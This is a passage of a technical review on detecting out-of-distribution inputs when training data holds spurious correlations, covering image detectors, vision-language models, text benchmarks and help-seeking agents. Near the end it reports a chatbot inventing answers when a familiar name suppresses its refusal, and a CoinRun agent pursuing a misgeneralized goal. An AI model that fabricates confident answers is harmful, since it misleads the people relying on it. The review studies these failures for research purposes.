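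A few training images that break the correlation may be enough, though. SPROD did well on UrbanCars, where the two rarest groups have ten images each out of 7,990. Zohrabi and colleagues also cut the training sets to a few images per minority group while preserving the correlation, and both SPROD and nearest neighbours kept most of their performance. The strongest correlation they tested was 95%, so they did not measure performance at 100%.

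SPROD also needs the exceptions to resemble another class. Most shortcuts in Spurious ImageNet belong to only one class. Bird feeders appear with hummingbirds, but a hummingbird without a feeder doesn't look like another class without feeders, so there is no particular reason for it to be misclassified using the class means. Zohrabi and colleagues acknowledge that this dataset fits their method less well. Another limit is that with two classes, SPROD can form at most two groups per class, while each class in UrbanCars has four combinations of background and nearby object.

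### The features matter as much as the score

Zohrabi and colleagues got their main results with a frozen network. Fine-tuning ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, at correlations of r = 0.5 and r = 0.9, generally made detection worse. Fine-tuning hurt feature-based scores most, while the stronger correlation mainly hurt output-based scores.

Frozen features also compare well with the training methods. With a frozen ResNet-18, SPROD reached an AUROC of 98.3% on Waterbirds. BackMix with the energy score reached 80.6% on a different network, and reweighting with the Mahalanobis distance stayed below 90%. The comparison is rough because these figures come from separate papers with different set-ups, but the gap is large.

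Part of the advantage probably comes from the pretraining data. ImageNet has dozens of bird classes, so the frozen network had already learned to recognize birds. A designer working with machine parts or tissue samples may not find a pretrained network that recognizes the relevant objects as well.

The choice of pretrained network can change the results as much as the choice of score. The table gives the average AUROC over the five spurious datasets for some of the ten networks that Zohrabi and colleagues tried.

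| Network | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbours | SPROD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 65.6% | 77.7% | 83.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 72.2% | 80.3% | 85.0% |
| DeiT-B | 71.3% | 78.9% | 84.6% |
| DINOv2-S | 83.1% | 79.7% | 87.2% |
| BiT-R50x1 | 84.2% | 81.6% | 87.1% |
| Swin-B | 80.0% | 84.3% | 90.1% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 84.8% | 86.1% | 89.8% |

With ResNet-18, replacing the Mahalanobis distance with SPROD adds about 17 points, while keeping the Mahalanobis distance and switching to ConvNeXt-B adds about 19. Among the older scores, the Mahalanobis distance beats nearest neighbours with DINOv2-S and BiT but does worse with the other five networks. SPROD's results vary least across networks, by about seven points.

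### Comparing images with class names

Zero-shot detectors need no training images of the familiar classes at all. They use a vision-language model such as CLIP, which learned from captioned images to place pictures and texts in a shared space, with a picture close to text that describes it. The designer writes a short prompt for each of the $K$ familiar classes, such as "a photo of a waterbird". Many versions add $M$ prompts for anything else, such as "an unrelated object". If $\mathbf{v}$ is the position of the image and $\mathbf{c}_i$ that of a prompt, a common score is

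$$S(x) = \max_{i \le K} \frac{e^{\text{sim}(\mathbf{v}, \mathbf{c}_i)/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K+M} e^{\text{sim}(\mathbf{v}, \mathbf{c}_j)/\tau}}$$

where sim is usually the cosine similarity and $\tau$ is a constant.

The additional prompts let the softmax assign probability to something other than the known classes, which an ordinary softmax cannot do. Suppose an empty lake has a similarity of 0.24 to the waterbird prompt, 0.20 to the landbird prompt and 0.26 to "an unrelated object", with $\tau = 0.01$. The score is 98% if the detector compares only the two bird prompts and 12% if it also includes the third.

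Lee, Cao and colleagues (2025) confirm in *An Empirical Analysis of VLM-based OOD Detection* that familiar images tend to be closer to their class prompts than OOD images are, and that subtracting the similarity to an OOD prompt separates the two better. They also find that these detectors tolerate image noise but are very sensitive to prompt wording.

Maximum concept matching, which uses only the class prompts, has a reported AUROC of 98.4% on Waterbirds, and a later method that adds neutral prompts has 99.0%. But the results depend heavily on the setup. Two other papers report 93.3% and 90.3% for maximum concept matching on Waterbirds.

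These numbers aren't comparable with those of detectors that learn from the Waterbirds photographs. A zero-shot detector gets the meaning of "waterbird" from the name, so changing r in the training set would not change its score. Testing whether CLIP ignores shortcuts in its own training data would require objects that often appear together in captioned web images, such as hummingbirds and feeders.

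CLIP's image features also work well without text. Zohrabi and colleagues applied SPROD to them and got 99.0%, the same as the best zero-shot method. On this dataset, then, class names add no measurable benefit once the detector has the image features and some labelled photographs. Without labelled photographs, class names may still be the most practical option, as long as the familiar classes have names that the model understands.

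### Reading more layers

A detector that uses several layers might recover information lost by the final layer. The usual approach adds up scores from each layer, but the Mahalanobis version needs OOD images to weight the layers.

Newer methods avoid that step. *Prototype Fusion* (2026) computes class means at several layers and compares a new image with them by cosine similarity. *MM++* (2026) joins the final feature layer with a few earlier ones and measures a single Mahalanobis-type distance in the combined space. It chooses those earlier layers by how sharply the representation of the familiar data changes there. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) models all the layers together by finding a low-dimensional subspace that captures most of the familiar data's variation.

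*Mysteries of the Deep* (2025) tested layers one at a time in the zero-shot setting and found that no intermediate layer gave more than marginal, inconsistent improvements over the last. Combining several layers with the last one steadily reduced the share of OOD images that CLIP models accepted as in-distribution, but the effect differed for other networks.

None of these findings shows that the detectors help on spurious OOD inputs. *MM++*, for example, illustrates its method with digitally corrupted photographs as the OOD data, and detecting a blurred picture of a familiar object is a very different problem from detecting a picture of an empty lake. Earlier layers also encode the background, so adding them could make a familiar lake look even more familiar. Running these detectors on the Waterbirds and Spurious ImageNet tests would show whether they help.

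### Scoring only the object

A novelty detector can also reduce the influence of the background by leaving most of it out of the score. *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (Lee, Park and Kang, 2026) does this for object detectors, which draw a box around each object and name its class. Its score, PLUM, averages the features inside the box, scales the average to length one and measures the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean. It then ranks that distance only against those of familiar boxes that are similar in size and match on whether they touch the edge of the image.

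They trained on everyday photographs (PASCAL-VOC) or driving scenes (BDD100K) and tested on objects of other classes from two large photo collections. AUROC was between 91.5% and 97.5% across the four combinations of training and test data, higher than any compared method that used no outside model. Much of this came from ranking within similar boxes, which raised the average AUROC from 74.2% to 93.0% when training on everyday photographs.

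AUROC also depended on the layer. With the same ranking, it rose through the general-purpose layers to 93.0% at the last of them, then fell to between 60% and 82% in the layers built only to find and name the familiar classes. This is further evidence that class-specific training discards information needed to detect new objects. It also suggests a limit to how much reading more layers can help, since the most useful layer here was an intermediate one.

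The background still affects the score somewhat, because features inside the box also depend on pixels outside it. To measure this, Lee, Park and Kang placed boxes on empty background in familiar and OOD photographs. A score that depended only on objects would have an AUROC of 50% on these boxes. PLUM's AUROC was within six points of 50% in three of the four combinations, but it reached 73.5% in the fourth.

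They did not test PLUM on spurious OOD inputs. The approach looks promising because a box around a boat on a lake would exclude most of the water. But it relies on the object detector to place the box correctly. A detector that had learned to find waterbirds partly by the water might box a patch of lake, which would look familiar.

### Will larger pretrained models remove the problem?

Larger models tend to produce better features. On Spurious ImageNet, the AUROC of nearest-neighbour detection rose from 70.3% with ResNet-18 to 73.9% with ResNet-34, 77.4% with ResNet-50 and 80.2% with ResNet-101. If this trend continued, the problem might eventually disappear without any special detector.

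Li and colleagues tested that hope on twelve networks that differed in size and pretraining. They used the linear classifiers described earlier, trained on both familiar and OOD features, as a rough upper limit on what any detector could achieve with each network. On photographs of new classes, this limit rose extremely slowly with scale, and even for the largest DINOv2 model, ViT-G/14, it was still more than five points below a perfect AUROC.

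Li and colleagues found that the best of six standard detection scores for each network consistently fell short of the limit set by the linear classifier, and the gap was large even at the largest scale. As with the smaller networks, selecting the most informative feature directions closed much of the gap, but this selection requires OOD images.

These results don't directly settle the question for spurious inputs, because the new classes were hard to detect partly because they resembled familiar ones. A boat and a duck look much less alike than two dog breeds do, so larger models might solve the boat problem sooner. Li and colleagues call extensive pretraining over many classes a useful intervention but say it doesn't solve the problem.

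The evidence on spurious inputs is mixed. SPROD's AUROC on CelebA did not improve with depth across the four ResNets (63.6%, 61.4%, 61.6% and 62.8%). Its best average FPR95 with any of the ten networks was about 35%. Pretraining on more classes clearly helped the ImageNet classifiers that Neuhaus and colleagues tested, but some classes still scored poorly. Progress seems to depend on whether the network learned to represent the missing object during pretraining, which size alone doesn't guarantee.

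### Detectors fitted on known OOD data

Selecting the right features closes much of the gap, and a designer could try to do this by fitting the detector on known OOD images. Published gains from this approach can be very misleading, because the usual test fits the detector on half of an OOD dataset and scores it on the other half. This rules out memorising individual images, but a detector can still score well by learning to recognise that particular dataset.

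Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, measured how much of the gain remains on an OOD dataset not used for fitting. For each OOD dataset, they compared the usual test with one where they fitted the detector on all the other OOD datasets instead. They used 11 ImageNet networks and six network designs trained on CIFAR-100.

Their baseline, VarRatio, requires no OOD data and has no constant to tune. It uses the squared Mahalanobis distances $d_c(x)$ from an image to each class mean, computed from features scaled to length one:

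$$S_{\text{VarRatio}}(x) = \log \min_c d_c(x) - \log \operatorname{Var}_c\big(d_c(x)\big)$$

A low value here indicates a familiar image, which tends to be close to one class and at widely varying distances from the rest. The table gives the average AUROC of VarRatio and of several fitted detectors.

| What the detector fits on OOD data | ImageNet, usual test | ImageNet, unseen dataset | CIFAR-100, usual test | CIFAR-100, unseen dataset |
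|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (VarRatio) | 89.13% | 89.13% | 80.84% | 80.84% |
| One constant | 89.91% | 89.39% | 82.28% | 80.75% |
| Linear rule on 13 summary numbers | 92.09% | 90.15% | 85.23% | 80.42% |
| Neural network on the same 13 numbers | 93.37% | 89.84% | 87.62% | 79.77% |
| Linear rule on all the features | 98.91% | 91.65% | 94.51% | 74.70% |

On ImageNet, the linear rule on all the features appears to gain 9.78 points over the baseline, but the gain falls to 2.52 points on an unseen dataset. On CIFAR-100, an apparent gain of 13.67 points becomes a loss of 6.14 points, so the baseline, which needs no fitting, does better.

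The linear rule on all the features loses about twice as much on ImageNet as the neural network on 13 numbers, even though it has roughly a thousand parameters and the network has about 140,000. Ordinary overfitting therefore doesn't explain the difference. Lee and Kang trace it to information about which familiar class an image is near, which the full features contain and the 13 numbers don't. With the full features, a rule fitted on house numbers could learn, for example, that OOD images lie near the street sign class, which wouldn't help detect unfamiliar plants.

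Light tuning is safer. Tuning a single constant on a standard benchmark's one validation dataset did not inflate results on either ImageNet or CIFAR-100. Fitting on more OOD datasets also reduced the loss, which was still shrinking at the largest number tested.

Lee and Kang used general OOD collections, but the same risk applies to spurious inputs. SPROD avoids this risk because it has no constants to tune and uses no OOD images.

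## Does the same failure occur in language models and in agents that ask for help?

The same failure occurs in language models that read images as well as text. When a photograph shows an object's usual surroundings but not the object, these models report the object several times more often than when the surroundings are missing too. The evidence is less direct for text-only models and for agents that ask for help.

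### Reporting objects that aren't there

A classifier must pick one of its classes, but a multimodal language model can simply answer "no" when someone asks whether a photograph shows a fire hydrant. *SpurLens* tests how far a street scene pushes such a model towards "yes". The method finds the misleading cues automatically:

1. GPT-4 lists 32 things that often appear in photographs of the object. Further prompts filter out unsuitable ones, such as parts of the object itself.
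2. An object detector that accepts any written description scores every image for each remaining cue.
3. For each cue, the model under test answers three differently worded yes/no questions about the object. It answers them for the 50 or 100 images with the highest scores for the cue and for as many with the lowest.
4. The cue that changes the answers most counts as the model's shortcut for that object.

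The table gives the percentage of "yes" answers on images that did not contain the object, averaged over 100 ImageNet classes and 77 COCO categories.

| Model | ImageNet, cue present | ImageNet, cue absent | COCO, cue present | COCO, cue absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 12.1 | 0.5 | 13.5 | 1.8 |
| Qwen3.5 | 18.8 | 1.9 | 6.8 | 0.3 |
| Llama 3.2 | 9.0 | 0.5 | 18.1 | 3.8 |
| LLaVA-v1.6 | 18.4 | 1.0 | 21.8 | 2.7 |
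| GPT-4o-mini | 5.2 | 0.2 | 11.2 | 1.4 |

The cue made false reports 5 to 26 times as common. For LLaVA, the strongest cue for "bird" was a feeder, much like the feeders that ImageNet classifiers label as hummingbirds. These rates describe the worst cue the method found for each object, not a typical photograph. They are probably somewhat too high, because the method picks the cue with the largest effect and then measures it on the same images. A comparison with a random baseline suggests that chance doesn't explain the whole difference.

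Even so, the models did much better than the detectors in earlier sections. On Spurious ImageNet, three of them falsely reported the object in about 10% to 13% of the images with the cue, while SPROD accepted 58% of that collection. Part of the difference comes from the task, because each question names one object, whereas a detector can accept a photograph for resembling any of 100 classes.

The models also made the opposite error of missing objects whose usual cue was absent. GPT-4o-mini recognised 88.0% of COCO objects with the cue and 67.6% without it.

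In an experiment similar to the empty lake, *SpurLens* takes photographs with hand-drawn object outlines and deletes the patches that show the object before the model processes the image. On a set of ImageNet photographs with strong shortcuts, three models still reported the object in 32% to 50% of the images with the strongest cues and 20% to 37% of those with the weakest. When the image was entirely black, they did so in at most 7% of cases. The rates may be high partly because the deleted patches leave a hole in the shape of the object.

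Changing the prompt mostly reduces one error but increases the other. Each cell of the next table gives the percentage of false reports with the cue present, followed by the percentage of real objects the model recognised without their usual cue.

| Prompt | Qwen2-VL | Llama 3.2 | LLaVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 9.5 / 91.9 | 11.0 / 84.7 | 12.5 / 85.2 |
| Warning about misleading backgrounds | 16.4 / 89.3 | 15.1 / 87.0 | 24.6 / 91.2 |
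| Description of the image first | 4.0 / 82.3 | 7.6 / 84.4 | 5.6 / 72.0 |

Warning the models about backgrounds made false reports more common in all three. Asking for a description first made them rarer, but Qwen2-VL and LLaVA then missed many more real objects, while Llama missed almost no additional ones.

Some of the bias seems to be in the visual features. Simple classifiers trained on an image encoder's features, with no language model, also recognised objects less well without the usual cue. The gap was about six points, similar to Qwen2-VL's.

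### Class names against trained classifiers

CLIP could have shortcuts of its own despite its high zero-shot scores on Waterbirds. In *From What to How*, Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025) searched for them directly with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites CLIP's representation of an image as a sum of a few components from a large set. Many of these components correspond to something a person can recognise, such as a colour or a type of object.

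For each ImageNet class, they measured how much each component usually contributes to the match between the class's photographs and its name. They then looked for photographs of other things that matched the name strongly because one component's contribution was at least three standard deviations above its average. Checking the results by hand, they found 57 cases of spurious correlation. Another 175 cases were caused by words, because the name had two meanings, like "crane", or was a compound noun, or because the image contained misleading text.

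Dreyer and colleagues then used AUROC to measure how well CLIP separates real photographs of a class from misleading ones. They either matched the image features with the class name or trained a linear classifier on the same features from labelled photographs. Matching with the name separated real objects from cue-only images better than the trained classifiers did, but it did worse on ambiguous words and on text inside images. Larger CLIP models generally did better on both kinds.

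The choice of test images may have affected both results. Dreyer and colleagues found many of the misleading images by looking for cases where name matching failed, which puts that method at a disadvantage. But 50 of the spurious cues came from Neuhaus and colleagues, who had kept only photographs that fooled classifiers trained on ImageNet. That may put the linear classifiers at a disadvantage, since they also learned from ImageNet labels.

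Longer class descriptions raised the AUROC by 0.135 for names with two meanings but had almost no effect for spurious correlations (a change of −0.001, standard error 0.011). A fuller description can clarify which kind of crane is meant, but it doesn't weaken the model's association between hummingbirds and feeders.

A classifier can pick up a shortcut from its training labels. Dreyer and colleagues trained a linear classifier to detect melanoma from the features of a CLIP model specialised in skin lesions, and it treated a red tint as evidence against melanoma. When they made the photographs redder, accuracy on melanomas fell from 80.5% to 59.9%, while accuracy on other lesions rose from 68.1% to 82.8%. They then retrained the classifier after adding random amounts of "redness" to the features, and the drop in melanoma accuracy shrank from 20.6 to 5.1 points. Like most of the training methods,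 this fix requires knowing the shortcut.

### A shortcut in the benchmark

Some detectors use a language model's internal representations to identify unusual text. Saghir (2026), in *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, tested several of them on small models. One score measures how widely the representations of a text's words spread out and how much they drift between layers. It reached an AUROC of 0.919 with ordinary text messages as familiar data and spam as new data.

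On average, the spam messages were more than twice as long as the ordinary ones. Saghir grouped the messages by length and drew equal numbers of ordinary and spam messages from each group. The AUROC fell to 0.530, which is barely better than guessing.

Here the benchmark itself contains the shortcut. Unlike the boat on a lake, the spam was easy to detect because it differed from the familiar data in an incidental feature, its length. A score that responded to length could therefore look like one that responded to content. The matched test is closer to the boat problem, since a spam message of ordinary length is a new kind of input in a familiar form. The pasted outlines in Waterbirds could make a detector look better than it is, in the same way as the long messages.

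Not every score depended on length. With messages matched by length, another score fell only from 0.890 to 0.828 on the same task, and a third rose from 0.528 to 0.805. Matching also removes messages from the test, and in one of Saghir's analyses it kept only 30% of them, so the results apply only to lengths that occur in both groups.

A second problem remained after matching. On hateful and ordinary tweets, a linear classifier trained on labelled examples got an AUROC of 0.644 from nine features, so the features contained some useful information. A Mahalanobis distance fitted only to ordinary tweets got 0.444 from the same features, which means that it ranked hateful tweets as slightly more familiar than ordinary ones. Saghir explains this by splitting a group's average squared distance into two parts:

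$$\mathbb{E}_G[d^2] = (\nu_G-\mu)^\top P\,(\nu_G-\mu) + \operatorname{tr}(P\,C_G)$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean of the familiar data and $P$ is approximately its inverse covariance, while $\nu_G$ and $C_G$ are the mean and covariance of the group $G$. The first part measures how far the group's centre is from the familiar centre, and the second how spread out the group is. The hateful tweets' centre was farther away than the ordinary tweets' centre, which added 0.38 to the hateful tweets' average squared distance, but the hateful tweets were also more tightly clustered, which subtracted 2.08.

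The same could happen with photographs of empty lakes, which lack the variation that different birds add. Saghir tested only text, though, and the familiar data always formed a single class, so none of the tests involved a shortcut that predicted a training label. The reversal also occurred in only some tasks. In ten further evaluations, five scores were clearly above chance and five were inconclusive.

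### Familiar names

A chatbot that declines to answer when it lacks the facts is doing something like novelty detection. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), which summarises research from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), describes how this works in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A circuit that is active by default leads the model to say that it has too little information. When a question concerns someone well known, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, a "known entities" feature activates and inhibits this circuit. For an invented name, Michael Batkin, the feature stays inactive and the model declines to answer.

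When the researchers artificially switched on the "known answer" features, the model consistently gave the wrong answer that Michael Batkin plays chess. These features can also activate wrongly without intervention, when a name is familiar to the model but the model has no other information about the person. The familiar name suppresses the refusal, and the model makes up an answer.

As with the boat on a lake, a familiar part of the input gets it past a safeguard even though the part that matters is missing. But the mechanism is different, because a name isn't background, and recognising one is fairly good evidence that the model knows something about the person. The question may also be in distribution, since people often ask chatbots about obscure figures. Anthropic notes that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts. The work shows that the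 misfire can happen but doesn't estimate how often.

### How many cases reach a person

Suppose a system refers the cases its detector flags to a person and handles the rest itself. On Waterbirds at r = 0.7, the energy score accepted about 74% of spurious and 37% of non-spurious OOD inputs. At those rates, the system would refer about 13 of 50 unfamiliar cases if they were spurious and about 31 if they were not.

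The person also receives false alarms, because the threshold flags 5% of familiar cases. The table assumes 950 familiar cases in addition to the 50 unfamiliar ones.

| | Unfamiliar cases are spurious | Unfamiliar cases are non-spurious |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar cases referred | 13 | 31 |
| Unfamiliar cases missed | 37 | 19 |
| Familiar cases referred | 48 | 48 |
| Share of referrals that are unfamiliar | 21% | 40% |

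The figure of 13 is rough because the acceptance rate for spurious inputs had a standard deviation of 13 points across training runs. One standard deviation either way would give between 6 and 19 referrals. Still, the detector does better than referring the same number of cases at random, which would catch only about three of the 50.

*Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that missed detections may let an agent operate dangerously, while false alarms cause needless shutdowns or teach operators to ignore alerts. An operator who finds that four out of five referrals are routine might well stop reading them carefully.

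### An agent that asks too late

The arithmetic treats cases as separate, but an agent acts step by step, so the timing of its requests for help matters too. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, using CoinRun, a simple video game in which an agent runs and jumps to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right of the level, so the agent learned to go right. In testing, the coin could be anywhere, and the agent ran past it to the right-hand wall.

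Trinh and colleagues let the agent ask for help at any step. A second agent, trained on the test levels, then chose the action for that step. They tried seven signals for when to ask:

- Five measured how unsure the agent was about its next action: its highest action probability, its highest logit, the probability and the logit of the action it actually chose, and the entropy of all its action probabilities.
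- Two came from Deep SVDD, a novelty detector that learns to map familiar observations close to a central point and treats distant ones as new. One version used the raw game image and the other used the agent's internal features.

They set the thresholds from training runs and compared the signals at equal rates of asking, over 1,000 test levels.

Every signal did better than never asking for help. The five confidence signals performed about equally, and Deep SVDD on the agent's features beat them. But asking at random steps also beat all five and roughly matched Deep SVDD.

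The confidence signals mostly triggered requests for help at the right-hand wall, after the agent had already passed the coin, and rarely when the coin came into view. The wall without a coin is this experiment's closest equivalent to an empty lake in Waterbirds, but the agent's confidence did drop there, unlike that of the Waterbirds classifiers. This may be partly because training levels ended when the agent took the coin, so it had rarely spent time at the wall. Trinh and colleagues suspect that random requests worked well because many of them came early, while the helper could still steer the agent to the coin. Deep SVDD on the agent's features also triggered requests throughout the level, but these had no detectable connection to the coin.

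To find out why, Trinh and colleagues trained two request rules on the test levels, which a designer normally couldn't do. The rule given the game image asked for help in 11.4% of steps when the coin was visible and never when it wasn't. The rule given the agent's internal features asked less often when the coin was visible (6.1% against 13.4%). It asked near ledges, where the coin often was. They conclude that the agent's features don't represent the coin at all. Feature collapse would predict this, because a coin that is always in the same place during training adds nothing to the rule "go right".

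### The same signals in 19 environments

Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) extended the comparison to 19 environments in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*: three grid mazes, 11 video games and five robot-arm tasks. The agent could hand control to an expert or take it back at any step. Each step under the expert's control reduced the agent's reward by a fixed fraction of the average reward per step, and the researchers averaged the results over a range of these penalties.

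The agent had no access to the expert during training, so the designers chose the thresholds by simulating the setup on the training tasks, with a weakened copy of the agent standing in for the agent and the real agent acting as the expert. In most environments, thresholds chosen with access to the real test conditions did little better, which suggests that badly chosen thresholds weren't the main problem.

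They tried several confidence signals, including the energy score, along with Deep SVDD on combinations of raw observations, internal features and action probabilities. No method came first in more than three of the 19 environments, and asking at random with a tuned probability was among the more successful. The confidence signals significantly outperformed Deep SVDD in 10 environments, the reverse of the CoinRun result. A request rule trained on the test tasks did substantially better than the best of these methods in 10 environments, so these methods missed some of the available information about when to ask.

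The agent's representation again lacked some of that information. Among the rules trained on the test tasks, those given raw observations did better in 15 environments than those given only the agent's internal features or outputs.

Neither Trinh and colleagues nor Danesh and colleagues tested spurious OOD inputs directly. Their test tasks moved the coin, enlarged a maze or changed the colours of the blocks, but the agent could still reach a goal. One could test spurious inputs directly by putting the agent in a familiar setting with the goal object missing or replaced, then recording whether it asked for help before acting.
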